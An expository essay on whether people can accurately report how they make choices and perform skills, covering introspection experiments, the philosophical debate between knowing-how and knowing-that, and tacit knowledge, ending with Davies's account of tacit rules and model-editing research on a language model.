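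Nisbett and Wilson do not report such a comparison for the stocking experiment, but they do for several others. Students who read the Updike passage without the description of the crib predicted that the description would have increased the passage's impact, and their predictions closely matched the mistaken reports of students who had read the description. Bibb Latané and John Darley (1970) found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. Their participants insisted that the other people had not influenced them, and people who only heard about the experiments also said that bystanders would make no difference.

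The most detailed comparison comes from an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The experimenters independently varied whether the file described her as attractive, gave her superb academic credentials, said she spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and mentioned a serious car accident. They also varied a fifth detail, whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how each detail had affected each rating. Observers, who never saw the file, answered questions such as how a person's attractiveness would affect how much they liked her. The correlations compare average answers across the five details.

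| Rating | Readers' reports with observers' predictions | Readers' reports with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Readers accurately reported what influenced their judgments only when judging intelligence, and there the observers' predictions correlated 0.98 with the actual effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a highly accurate report is no evidence of awareness unless it is more accurate than an observer's.

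The agreement on wrong answers is better evidence for their theory than the agreement on right ones. Readers and observers could both be right about intelligence for different reasons, the readers because they remembered their thinking and the observers because they knew how people usually judge intelligence. But two independent methods would be unlikely to produce the same mistakes.

But each correlation rests on only five details. If we treat those five as a sample of details that might have mattered, the 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.14 runs from about −0.85 to 0.91, so the reports could be nearly useless or very good. Averages can also hide what individuals know. If the spilled coffee made half the readers like the applicant more and the other half like her less by the same amount, and every reader correctly reported the effect on their own judgment, the average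 effect and the average report would both be zero. An observer who predicted no effect would match the average perfectly without knowing, as each reader did, how the coffee had affected that reader.

Smith and Miller replied to Nisbett and Wilson in 1978, arguing that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests. In their reanalysis of Nisbett and Bellows' data, they found clear evidence that the readers had access to their own mental processes. They also objected that nobody could falsify the thesis as stated, partly because Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the processes that people supposedly can't report. A defender could therefore always say that whatever people reported correctly was not one of those processes. Smith and Miller recommended studying when people have access instead of whether they have it. Wilson conceded in 2002 that the 1977 claims had gone too far,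 according to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*.

### When people can report how they decided

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, proposed an account of when verbal reports are reliable. People can report what they are attending to while it is still in short-term memory, so thinking aloud during a task should give a fairly good record of the thoughts they attend to. If an experimenter asks much later, or about something the person never attended to, the person has to infer an answer.

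Many of the questions in Nisbett and Wilson's review invited inference of this kind because they came after a delay or called for a general reason instead of a memory. Some required a comparison that no participant had made. A woman who read the file that mentioned the spilled coffee had never rated the same applicant without it, so she had no memory of the difference it made. Nisbett and Wilson accept part of this point, saying that their studies do not show that people could never be accurate, for instance if an experimenter interrupted them in the middle of a decision.

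Ericsson and Simon found only one study that claimed to catch people contradicting what they said while doing a task. William Verplanck and Stuart Oskamp had people sort illustrated cards into two piles and state the rule they were following. When the experimenters rewarded correct sorting, people put the card in the right pile on 71.8 percent of trials but stated a correct or related rule on only 48.4 percent. This looks like competence without report until we allow for guessing. If people know the answer on a proportion k of trials and guess on the rest, they will get half of their guesses right:

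k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.718, so k = 0.436.

They therefore knew the right pile on about 44 percent of trials, slightly less often than they stated a suitable rule. Donelson Dulany and Daniel O'Connell (1963), who made this correction, also repeated the experiment. On all but 11 of 34,408 trials, people put the card where they had said they would. This consistency doesn't prove that the rule produced the choice, because someone who picked a pile on a hunch and then announced a rule to fit it would be just as consistent.

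Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested reports against estimates of what drove people's choices. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, with a table describing both options on nine attributes. In the standard model of such choices, a person gives each option the value

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉,

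where x is the option's score on an attribute and w is how much the person cares about that attribute, and then picks the option with the higher value. Suppose size has a weight of 0.75 and kitchen quality a weight of 0.20. A home that scores 0.5 higher on size and 0.8 lower on its kitchen still wins, because 0.75 × 0.5 is 0.375 and 0.20 × 0.8 is only 0.16. The attributes changed from trial to trial, so Morris and colleagues could estimate each person's weights from the choices and compare them with the weights the person reported afterwards. They also fitted models of common shortcuts, such as deciding on a single attribute.

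The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. About half the people in the home studies used a single attribute, so they only had to name it to get a perfect score. Without such people, the averages were 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants did less well at saying which combination of shortcuts they had used. Between 35 and 47 percent got this right, compared with about 17 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. The correlations for homes were higher than decision scientists expected. Morris and colleagues asked 147 of them to predict the average, and their mean prediction was 0.44.

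Morris and colleagues also compared participants with observers, in a harder test for participants than the job applicant comparison. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and earned more money for describing that person's weights and method accurately. The observers' average correlation was still lower than the participants', by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. People therefore knew something about their choices that was not apparent from the choices themselves.

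Morris and colleagues think direct introspection is a plausible explanation, but participants could also have relied on memories of past choices or accurate beliefs about their own tastes. Those alternatives are harder to support because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the person they were describing.

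These results are compatible with the stocking experiment. Participants saw every relevant attribute in a table, were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, and then answered questions that listed the same nine attributes. Failing to mention a preference for whichever home was on the right would not have lowered anyone's accuracy score. People may therefore know how much they care about size and still miss an influence such as position. Morris and colleagues suggest using subtle visual cues to change how people weight the attributes, then checking whether their reports change too.

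A study of response times suggests that people can miss one cause while being accurate about the rest. *Limits on Introspection* found that people could estimate quite accurately how long they had taken on a single task, but their estimates left out the delay that a second task caused.

### Reasons for choices people did not make

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) devised an experiment that could make a person's stated reason false in an individual case. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the person the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time, or about 26 percent counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. Johansson and Hall called this failure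 to notice *choice blindness*.

Some people justified their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none. Earrings can't have been his reason for choosing her, so his report was false whatever his real reason was.

It is less clear what this implies about explanations of choices that nobody has tampered with. Johansson and Hall found that people explained swapped and genuine choices with very similar confidence, detail and emotion, which suggests that they may improvise both kinds of explanation. But someone who remembers a reason and someone who invents one could sound equally sure, so the similarity doesn't prove that the explanations have the same source. The experimenter had also given people false evidence about their choice, and they had no reason to doubt that evidence.

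In a version with text, Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two AI-written responses, then secretly swapped their choice for the other response on four trials each. Participants detected 9 percent of the swaps. When they did not report a swap, some justified the choice with features of the response they had rejected, some wrote only vague praise, and some gave reasons that fitted their original choice. In the last group, memory of the original choice seems to have shaped the explanation.

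How often people detect the changes also depends on what they are judging. Wu, who also ran a version of the test on language models, notes that in studies of moral and political attitudes, people detected between a third and a half of the changes at the time. A low detection rate for unfamiliar faces is therefore weak evidence about how well people know their reasons for decisions that matter to them.

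### Split-brain patients

In experiments on healthy people, the speaker has usually seen the cause of their behaviour, or could have. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux (1978) studied P.S., a teenage patient whose speech system had not received this information. Surgeons had cut his corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the brain's hemispheres, to control severe epilepsy. After this operation, a picture flashed to the right of where the patient is looking reaches only the left hemisphere, which usually controls speech, and a picture flashed to the left reaches only the right hemisphere.

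Gazzaniga and LeDoux flashed a chicken claw to P.S.'s left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, pointed to a chicken, and his left hand pointed to a shovel. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. In another case, the experimenters flashed the word "walk" to a patient's right hemisphere. The patient stood up and explained that he was going to get a Coke.

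The speaking hemisphere had seen the claw and could see the hand pointing at the shovel, but it had no information about the snow. It was in much the same position as Nisbett and Wilson's observers, and it gave an explanation that an observer might have given. Gazzaniga called the system that produces such explanations the *interpreter*.

The experimenters knew that the snow scene had not reached the patient's speech system, so the patient could not have been hiding the true reason or have forgotten it. The stockings experiment can't rule out those possibilities. Cases like this show that a person can give a fluent and apparently sincere explanation without any access to the cause of their behavior.

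Split-brain studies can't show how often people with intact brains invent reasons for their actions, because in those people the hemispheres share the information that the patients' speaking hemisphere lacked. Few split-brain patients had a right hemisphere that could understand words well enough for such tests, and all of them had a history of severe epilepsy. Besides the patients' memorable answers, we would need to know how often they said "I don't know" in the same situation to learn how strongly they tend to invent reasons.

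### Catching a ball and teaching an operation

Ericsson and Simon would expect skilled performers to give incomplete reports, because the detailed steps of perception and movement generally don't enter short-term memory, and practice makes other steps automatic. Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010) tested this with people catching balls.

Suppose a ball flies towards a catcher with horizontal speed u and lands after time T. Ignoring air resistance and the catcher's height, its height at time t is ½gt(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the catcher is standing where the ball will land, it is a distance u(T − t) away. The angle α between the catcher's gaze and the ground then satisfies

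tan α = ½gt(T − t) / u(T − t) = gt / 2u.

The tangent therefore rises at a steady rate, and the catcher's gaze keeps rising until the catch. If the catcher is too far back, the gaze rises and then falls as the ball lands in front. If the catcher is too far forward, the tangent rises faster and faster and the ball goes overhead. A catcher can get to the right place by running so that the gaze keeps rising in the right way, without working out where the ball will land. Earlier work by McLeod and Dienes indicated that fielders do this.

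Reed and colleagues found that most people could not describe how their gaze would move when they imagined a catch. Many could not pick out the correct description even right after catching a ball. Some confidently chose descriptions of gaze movements that would have made them miss.

This is stronger evidence than a failure to state Reber's grammar, because the questions were about the quantity that appears to guide the skill, and people only had to recognise the answer. The geometry requires a successful catcher's gaze to move in roughly this way whatever cue they steer by, so people who chose the wrong description were wrong about what their eyes had done. To conclude that they also misreported their method, we need the evidence that fielders steer by the angle of gaze.

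The educational psychologists David Feldon and Richard Clark have argued that when experts teach, they leave out much of what they do because they make decisions automatically. Clark and colleagues (2012) measured these omissions by asking expert trauma surgeons how to insert a temporary shunt into the femoral artery, the main artery of the thigh. Surgeons who described the procedure from memory left out nearly 70 percent of the necessary decision steps.

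The researchers got their list of necessary steps mainly from a structured interview with one other surgeon, and a further surgeon checked it. So an expert could describe the missing steps when interviewed systematically. Some apparent omissions may also reflect differences in how surgeons operate, since the researchers did not compare each description with that surgeon's own operations. The result is better evidence that experts give incomplete instructions than that they can't describe their skill. A better interview might recover the decisions a surgeon left out, but it might not help a catcher who is already confident in the wrong account.

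## The philosophical debate over knowing-how and knowing-that

In one study, many people who could catch a ball chose a wrong description of how their gaze had moved while they did it. Philosophers disagree about what such people know. Intellectualists hold that anyone who knows how to catch knows a fact about catching, even if they can't put it into words. Their opponents hold that the skill isn't knowledge of a fact. The study would refute intellectualists who claim that skilled people can state what they know, but most don't claim this.

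### Ryle's regress

Gilbert Ryle opposed the doctrine that acting intelligently requires first considering a rule and then acting on it. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them, yet he plays badly. He may not think of the right maxim when he needs it, and if he does, he may not see how it applies to the position.

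This is a case of report without competence. An intellectualist could answer that the bad player lacks some further piece of knowledge, such as when to use each maxim. Ryle used a regress argument to rule out that answer, first in the 1945 lecture behind this paper and then in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Philosophers disagree about how best to reconstruct it. One version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* has premises along these lines:

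1. Anyone who does something uses their knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing that some proposition is true.
3. To use knowledge of a proposition, a person must contemplate that proposition.
4. Contemplating a proposition is itself doing something.

Suppose a woman catches a ball. She uses her knowledge of how to catch (premise 1), which is knowledge of some proposition p (premise 2), so she must contemplate p (premise 3). Contemplating is also something she does, so she must use her knowledge of how to contemplate p, which requires contemplating another proposition q, and so on without end. She could therefore never catch the ball. People do catch balls, so at least one premise is false. Ryle rejected premise 2, which is intellectualism. He compared the doctrine to a world where people can get money only by borrowing it and nobody has any to lend.

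Intellectualists reject other premises. Carl Ginet (1975) rejected premise 3, arguing that a person leaving a room can turn the knob and push without thinking about it, while still acting on the knowledge that this opens the door. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson (2001) argued that premise 1 holds only for intentional actions. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses his knowledge of how to tumble, while a clumsy person who falls over does not. On their view, the regress stops because contemplating a proposition need not be intentional. For example, a driver can brake at a red light without intentionally contemplating the proposition that the light is red.

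These replies work against the version of the regress argument above, but Ryle wrote about intelligent action, which need not be intentional. Brian Weatherson (2017) revived the argument on this basis. A driver who remembers to check the blind spot may not have intended to remember, but remembering at the right moment is part of driving well. If every intelligent use of knowledge draws on more know-how, and know-how is knowledge of facts, the regress starts again. An intellectualist can reply that remembering at the right moment is evidence that the driver knows how to drive, even though no further knowledge guided the remembering.

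This reply seems right to the extent that knowledge must at some point lead to action without further guidance, but Ryle needs that to be true as well. Stanley points out that if using a known fact always took further know-how, using know-how might take further know-how too, and Ryle would face the same regress. The argument therefore refutes the view that a person consults a rule before every intelligent act, but not the claim that a skilled person knows facts and acts on them directly. According to the encyclopedia, some scholars think Ryle wanted only the weaker conclusion, although he promises in his lecture to prove that knowledge-how "cannot be defined in terms of knowledge-that".

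Ryle borrowed another example from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. His teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this as one more premise but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. More premises won't help, because he lacks the ability to move from premises to a conclusion. Likewise, any system that follows stored rules must carry out some operations without looking up a rule for them.

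### Skill as a disposition

Ryle held that knowing how is a disposition to act intelligently, which a person exercises in the performance itself. A clever move need not come with an extra act of thinking that makes it clever, just as a tidy room need not contain an extra piece of furniture that makes it tidy. Such dispositions differ from blind habits. A circus seal can learn a complicated trick by drill, but a recruit who learns to read maps also learns to notice and correct mistakes.

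On this view, describing a skill takes different abilities from exercising it. Ryle wrote that giving advice requires three techniques in addition to knowing how to behave: abstracting, expressing and impressing. Someone might have those techniques without behaving well, or the reverse. Ryle still thought it was always possible in principle to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, and that writers such as Izaak Walton had extracted the principles of fishing from the practice of people who could already fish. An accurate report is then a theory of one's own practice, which a skilled person may be poor at producing.

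Competence, as measured by reliable success, is not enough for know-how, as an example from Katherine Hawley (2003) shows. Susie wants to annoy Joe and thinks that smoking will do it. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but whenever Susie smokes she unconsciously taps on her cigarette pack, and he can't stand the tapping. She succeeds every time, but she would give a false report if someone asked how she did it. Philosophers on both sides of the debate agree that she doesn't know how to annoy Joe.

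Susie differs from a ball player who misdescribes his gaze. Her plan to annoy Joe with smoke failed, so she annoyed him only by accident. The ball player planned to watch the ball and run to it, and he did roughly that, though he was wrong about some details. A false report therefore casts doubt on someone's know-how only when the error concerns the plan they relied on.

### Knowing that a way is a way

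Stanley and Williamson argue for intellectualism from grammar. "Mary knows how to play the piano" has the same form as "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper". On the standard theory in linguistics, the second sentence is true if Mary knows a proposition that answers the question of where to find one, such as that the station kiosk sells them. By the same reasoning, Mary knows how to play the piano if she knows an answer to the question of how she could play it. She needs only one answer, just as a person with a single recipe knows how to make pasta.

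They add one condition. In the example that *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* quotes, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if there is some relevant way w such that

- Hannah knows that w is a way for her to ride a bicycle, and
- she entertains this proposition under a practical mode of presentation.

A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something. A man who sees a shopper in a mirror may notice that the shopper's coat is torn without realising that he is looking at himself. Once he realises this, he thinks about the same torn coat in a different way and acts differently.

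Critics object that other languages don't share the English pattern. Italian has both *sa nuotare*, literally "knows to swim", and *sa come nuotare*, "knows how to swim". Some philosophers claim that *sa come nuotare* can be true of a person who can't swim while *sa nuotare* is false, which suggests that English uses one phrase for two different states. An intellectualist can reply that *sa come nuotare* is ambiguous. It may mean that a person knows how people in general can swim, or that they know how they themselves can swim, and it matches *sa nuotare* only in the second sense.

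Early intellectualists denied that know-how requires ability. They held that a pianist who loses her arms still knows how to play, though she no longer can. Their opponents reply that she keeps a general ability and has lost only the means of using it. Both descriptions fit the facts, so a failure to perform does not by itself show that someone lacks know-how.

### Does "practical mode of presentation" explain anything?

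Stanley and Williamson need the clause about practical modes of presentation to handle cases like this one. A swimming instructor points to a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes her, so he now knows that this is a way for him to swim. But he might still drown if someone threw him into the pool. According to Stanley and Williamson, he knows the right proposition but doesn't grasp it practically.

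If the only way to find out who grasps the proposition practically is to see who can swim, the clause only renames the missing ability. Stanley and Williamson say that practical thinking "undoubtedly entails the possession of certain complex dispositions", but Ryle already thought that know-how was dispositions. John Koethe (2002) worried that the clause relies on the notion of know-how that it is supposed to help analyse. Glick (2015) argues in *Practical modes of presentation* that appealing to such modes cannot adequately solve the problem.

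Stanley later tried to avoid the clause by analyzing the word "could" more closely. On this reading, the beginner knows how he could swim after training, but knowing how to swim requires knowing how he could swim in his present physical state. Glick offers a further case against this reply. Mary, a skilled swimmer, loses her memory of how she swims, although nothing else about her body has changed. She then watches a recording of herself swimming the day before and learns that this is how she can swim in her present state, but she might still drown if she tried.

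Carlotta Pavese (2015) gave the clause more content by comparing practical representations to computer programs. A program breaks a task into primitive operations that the system can already execute, and ways of combining them. Representing a task practically means representing it through instructions one can carry out. For example, a machine that can add and count can multiply 6 by 4 by adding 6 four times. A machine that can't add could store the same instruction as a line of text but couldn't carry it out.

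For catching, the program might include instructions to move back when the tangent of the gaze angle is rising at an increasing rate, and forward when its rise is slowing. A spectator could read and believe these instructions but be unable to detect the change in time to act on it. The catcher's version would consist of operations that the catcher's eyes and legs can perform, and the catcher might be unable to describe any of them.

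This explains a complex skill by simpler ones and how they combine, rather than just renaming it, so experimenters could test it. If two tasks share an operation, for example, damage to that operation should impair both. But the account leaves the primitive operations unexplained and only assumes that the system can perform them. It also requires evidence that the catcher stores anything like instructions, because a mechanism linking eye movements directly to the legs could produce the same catches. Even if the catcher runs such a program, Pavese still has to show that running it amounts to knowing that something is true. Her account turns the clause into a hypothesis that could be right about some skills and wrong about others.

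Neil Levy (2017) and Ellen Fridland (2014, 2017) similarly object that the representations that control fine movement don't seem to involve concepts, whereas Stanley and Williamson's theory is about thinking of a way to act. Pavese later replied that nonconceptual representations can also be practical, because they too break a task into operations that the system can perform. This reply brings the theory closer to the science of movement, but it also extends "knowledge of a fact" to states that look very different from ordinary beliefs.

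### Know-how acquired by luck

If know-how is a kind of knowledge-that, then whatever prevents someone from having knowledge-that should also prevent them from having know-how. Since Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper, most philosophers have agreed that a justified true belief isn't knowledge if it is true by luck. For example, someone who happens to read the correct time from a stopped clock doesn't know what time it is.

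Ted Poston (2009) and Yuri Cath (2011) argued that know-how can survive luck of this kind. In Cath's example, Charlie knows almost nothing about light fittings and looks up how to change a bulb in *The Idiot's Guide to Everyday Jobs*. The instructions are accurate and he understands them perfectly. But the book's disgruntled author made the other instructions misleading, and Charlie was very lucky to look up a task she had described correctly. He now seems to know how to change a bulb, but his belief about the method is true by luck and so doesn't seem to be knowledge. If both judgments are right, know-how isn't knowledge-that.

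Stanley replies that ordinary speakers are just as tolerant of luck in other cases. Suppose a teacher gives each child in a class a slip with a city's name on it, and only one slip has "Vienna". We might say that the child with that slip knows what the capital of Austria is, even though the child's belief is true by luck. If so, the light bulb case doesn't show that know-how is special. Other philosophers don't share Cath's intuition, and an experimental study by Carter, Pritchard and Shepherd (2019) had mixed results.

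Hawley also notes that success from a lucky guess doesn't seem to show know-how. A man who cuts the right wire on a bomb by chance didn't know how to defuse it. Charlie's luck lay instead in finding good instructions, and once he had them he could change any number of similar bulbs. Adam Carter and Duncan Pritchard use a similar distinction to argue that know-how is compatible with luck in a person's surroundings but not with luck that intervenes between the method and the success.

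The objection challenges the claim that know-how is ordinary factual knowledge, but it has little bearing on whether reports match performance. Charlie can change the bulb and accurately describe how, whether or not he counts as having knowledge, because luck affects how he came by the method and not whether he follows the method he describes.

### The appeal to amnesia and motor skill

Charles Wallis (2008) and Michael Devitt (2011) relied on psychology instead of intuitions about cases. Psychologists distinguish *declarative* memory, for facts and events, from *procedural* memory, for skills, partly because H.M. improved at mirror tracing without remembering that he had practised. The argument against intellectualism runs as follows:

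1. The procedural system is distinct from the declarative system.
2. Know-how for motor skills lies entirely in the procedural system.
3. All knowledge of facts lies entirely in the declarative system.
4. Therefore some know-how does not require knowledge of facts.

In *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, Stanley and Krakauer (2013) deny premise 2. They divide a motor skill into *motor acuity*, the precision with which a person carries out a chosen movement, and knowledge of what to do. For example, an archer knows that she can begin by fitting an arrow to the bow, and a tennis player who sees where her opponent is standing may switch from a groundstroke to a drop shot. They also borrow Aristotle's point that skilled people can make mistakes on purpose. Their explanation is that a skill involves knowing what one could do, which gives a person voluntary control over whether to do it.

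Stanley and Krakauer, like Pavese, point out that H.M. couldn't intentionally begin the task until someone had told him again what it was. Stanley and Krakauer conclude that he improved his acuity but did not acquire a motor skill. His need for instructions weakens premise 2, since the procedural system alone didn't enable him to do the task. But the instructions don't explain why he traced the star better on the third day than on the first. Stanley and Krakauer accept that acuity may not require knowledge of facts, so they concede to their opponents the part of the performance that improved. The remaining dispute is largely about whether to call that part "skill".

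Stanley had earlier replied differently, suggesting that procedural memory might also consist of knowledge of propositions. Declarative memory already includes both general facts and personal episodes, so perhaps procedural memory contains propositions about ways to act. Schwartz and Drayson answer in *Intellectualism and the argument from cognitive science* that this shows only that intellectualism is logically consistent with the science, whereas Wallis and Devitt claimed that the best explanation of skilled behaviour does not rely on propositions.

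The two sides mean different things by a propositional state. In cognitive science, a propositional representation has a sentence-like structure, and its parts affect how the system processes it. Stanley leaves open how the brain realises knowledge of a proposition, so he can attribute such knowledge to a person whose brain contains no sentence-like representation of it. Schwartz and Drayson take no side on intellectualism, but they object that its defenders cite findings from cognitive science when these seem helpful and reinterpret them when they don't.

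### Rules that a person follows but cannot state

A philosopher can hold that skilled people follow rules they may not be able to state. Jerry Fodor argued in 1968 that a computer's knowledge of how to multiply can consist in running a sequence of rule-governed operations. If the mind is also computational, human skills could consist of such sequences even when people can't describe them. The rules would then be tacit knowledge, meaning information that guides what people do even though they can't state it.

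Fodor thought that critics of intellectualism had confused knowing how to do something with knowing how to explain it. As Stanley and Krakauer report, he pointed out that dogs, cats and young children know how to do many things they can't explain. Explaining is a skill that requires at least a general facility with words.

Ryle had already dismissed talk of "implicit" knowledge as a "shuffle". If a chess player never formulates a maxim and might not recognise it when told, Ryle saw no gain in saying that the player knows it implicitly, since a fool might also know the maxim and still misapply it. Fodor's computer example answers part of this complaint, because a computer executes a stored instruction through the way its parts work, without having to consider the instruction first. But a machine's behaviour may fit a rule that it doesn't store. One machine might multiply by repeated addition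 and another by looking up answers in a table, and both would give 24 for 6 times 4. Observers would need further evidence, such as whether larger multipliers take longer, to tell which method each machine used.

Devitt thinks that skills probably consist of rules that the system embodies but doesn't represent. According to Schwartz and Drayson, he supports this view partly by citing work in connectionism, which models thinking with artificial neural networks. Research on trained systems has thus long played some part in the debate. Fodor drew on programs made of explicit instructions, while Devitt drew on networks that may contain none. Martin Davies, in his account of tacit knowledge, tries to specify when a system knows a rule rather than merely behaves in accordance with it.

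Practice may also change how a person's rules relate to their performance. Hubert Dreyfus compared rules to training wheels, which a cyclist has to take off, not just stop noticing, to become skilled. In *Metacognitive Skill Learning*, Conway-Smith (2026) applies an older psychological theory, in which practice turns explicit strategies into automatic routines, to skill at monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. He proposes that it could also guide the design of AI systems. If Dreyfus is right, an expert who explains her performance by reciting the rules she learned as a beginner may give a false report, because she no longer follows them. On Conway-Smith's account, the same report might still describe roughly what she does, although she no longer has to think about it.

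### What each view says about reports

Stanley argues that requiring factual knowledge to be expressible in words is either too easy to meet or too strict. He imagines a punch-drunk boxer who is expert at fighting left-handers but can't give an informative description of how he does it. But the boxer can swing his fists and say, "This is how you fight a southpaw." If words like "this" count, he has stated what he knows. If they don't, plenty of other factual knowledge can't be put into words either. For example, someone who sees the edge of a mysterious object can know that this object is partly hidden without being able to say what it is.

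The argument separates knowledge from articulate description, but the boxer's sentence would make a poor report. It names no factor that anyone could vary to test whether his punches change, and people who only heard the words would learn nothing about how he fights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that he may show only part of his method on any one occasion, so "this" in his sentence wouldn't pick out all of it.

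False reports seem to raise a harder problem for intellectualists. Skilled ball players move their eyes ahead of the ball at some points in its flight but believe they track it the whole time. Their know-how can't consist in that belief, because it is false. Intellectualists usually reply that the players also have a true belief about the method, which shows in what they do. On Robert Stalnaker's account, believing something largely means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. A player who keeps catching balls by a certain method may then believe that it works, whatever he says about it. This reply preserves intellectualism, but it makes belief much more like the dispositions Ryle described.

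Some views lie between Ryle's and Stanley and Williamson's. Stanley and Krakauer hold that skill combines factual knowledge with acuity that may not be knowledge. John Bengson and Marc Moffett hold that a person who knows how to do something must be acquainted with a way of doing it and have a correct and complete conception of that way. In their example, a swimmer from the tropics knows the swimming motions that would help her escape an avalanche, but she doesn't know how to escape one because she has no idea what snow is.

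| View | Competence without report | False report | Report without competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryle | Expected, since describing a skill is a separate skill | Possible, since a person can act well and theorise badly | Expected, as with the chess player who recites maxims |
| Intellectualism | Possible, since a person may lack words for what they grasp practically | Possible, if a true belief guides the action and a false one shapes the report | Possible, if a person knows the fact but doesn't grasp it practically |
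| Stanley and Krakauer | Possible, since neither acuity nor factual knowledge has to be verbal | Possible, for the same reasons | Possible, if a person knows what to do but lacks the acuity |
| Bengson and Moffett | Possible, if a person has the right conception but no words for it | Evidence against know-how, if the report reveals a mistaken conception | Possible, if a person can describe a way without being acquainted with it |

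All four views allow for all three kinds of divergence. Bengson and Moffett's comes closest to making a prediction that could fail, because it implies that a person with a mistaken conception of their method doesn't know how to use it. But they could say the ball player has a correct conception that his words fail to express. A failed report therefore can't by itself refute Ryle or the intellectualists, and a successful one can't prove either side right, because Ryle agreed that some skilled people also describe their skills well.

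Evidence about what else a person can do with the information behind a skill would be more useful. Ryle held that knowing a fact involves being able to use it. He imagined someone who can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley but, when told how far Nettlebed is from Henley, can't work out how far Nettlebed is from Oxford. Ryle said this person no longer really knows the distance from Oxford to Henley. A similar test for a fielder could be whether she can use what guides her catching to judge, from the stands and without practice, whether another fielder will reach the ball. If she could, that would favour the view that she knows a fact about catching. If the information helped her only when she was running for the ball herself, there would be less reason to call it knowledge of a fact.

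## Tacit knowledge, and what makes a reason the one acted on

Intellectualists and their opponents agree that a fielder can catch well without being able to explain how she does it. Both therefore must say what makes a rule she can't state the one she follows, since her catches might fit several rules equally well.

In 1991, the British philosopher of language Michael Dummett proposed that someone knows something *explicitly* if suitable questions or prompting can get them to state it. The result of this test depends heavily on which prompts count as suitable. Most of Reber's learners fail if we ask them for the grammar, but Perruchet and Pacteau's students could recognise many of the legal letter pairs in a list. With enough prompting, a questioner may also teach people the answer instead of finding out whether they knew it.

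Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face among a thousand others, for example, but usually can't say how. He noted that the police learn more from a witness by offering pictures of noses and mouths to choose from. But the witness still can't say how they match a remembered nose to a picture, so Polanyi thought some of the knowledge remains tacit however good the questions are.

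Polanyi's example doesn't show that the witness follows a rule. As Budding explains in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), W. V. Quine raised this problem in 1970 against Noam Chomsky, who held that speakers tacitly know the grammar of their language. Many different sets of rules can fit the same speech, so Quine asked what makes one set the one that guides a speaker who can't state any of them.

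### One rule or a hundred entries

Martin Davies argued that whether a system tacitly knows a rule depends on what causes its behaviour. The system tacitly knows the rule only if one internal state is a common cause of all the performances the rule covers.

Gareth Evans, whose work Davies built on, gave an example that shows what this requires. It involves a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into 100 sentences such as "John is bald". One machine translates the language into English using a table of all 100 sentences. Another stores 20 entries, one for each word, and a rule for combining them. Like the machines that multiplied by different methods, these two give identical answers.

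An engineer could tell them apart by changing what they store. If she edits one entry in the first machine so that "John is bald" comes out as "Mary is bald", the other nine sentences about John don't change. If she changes the second machine's entry for John's name, all ten sentences change. By Davies's condition, the second machine tacitly knows what the name refers to, while the first only behaves as if it did. Experimenters can't edit people this way, but they can watch people learn and forget. If a speaker's understanding of all ten sentences about John disappears at once, it probably relied on a single state.

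Now suppose both machines output the report "I look up each word and combine the results". The report is false of the first machine but correctly predicts all 100 of its translations, so a tester who only compares reports with answers would accept it. If the first machine were asked for its general rule, "I don't use one" would be a faithful report. Similarly, some of Reber's learners may have had no grammar to state.

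### Tacit knowledge in a language model

Davies doubted that neural networks could meet his condition. He thought inputs with a shared meaning would need a shared physical property to set off the same internal process. In the second machine, John's name is the same symbol in every sentence. But a network may represent coffee with one pattern of activity in "drinking coffee" and a slightly different one in "a cup of coffee", so the two patterns may not set off the same process.

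Budding argues that this requirement is too strict for modern language models, which represent words with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers. She thinks this similarity can take the place of an identical symbol, as long as the network processes similar inputs through the same mechanism.

Her evidence that this happens comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022), who studied how a language model completes sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in". They disrupted the network's internal values until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored them piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. Values in certain middle layers mattered most. They then edited the weights in those layers to link the tower to a different city. The model also gave the new answer when they rephrased the question, while most of its answers about other things stayed the same. After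 an edit that linked the tower to Berlin, for example, the model described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to it.

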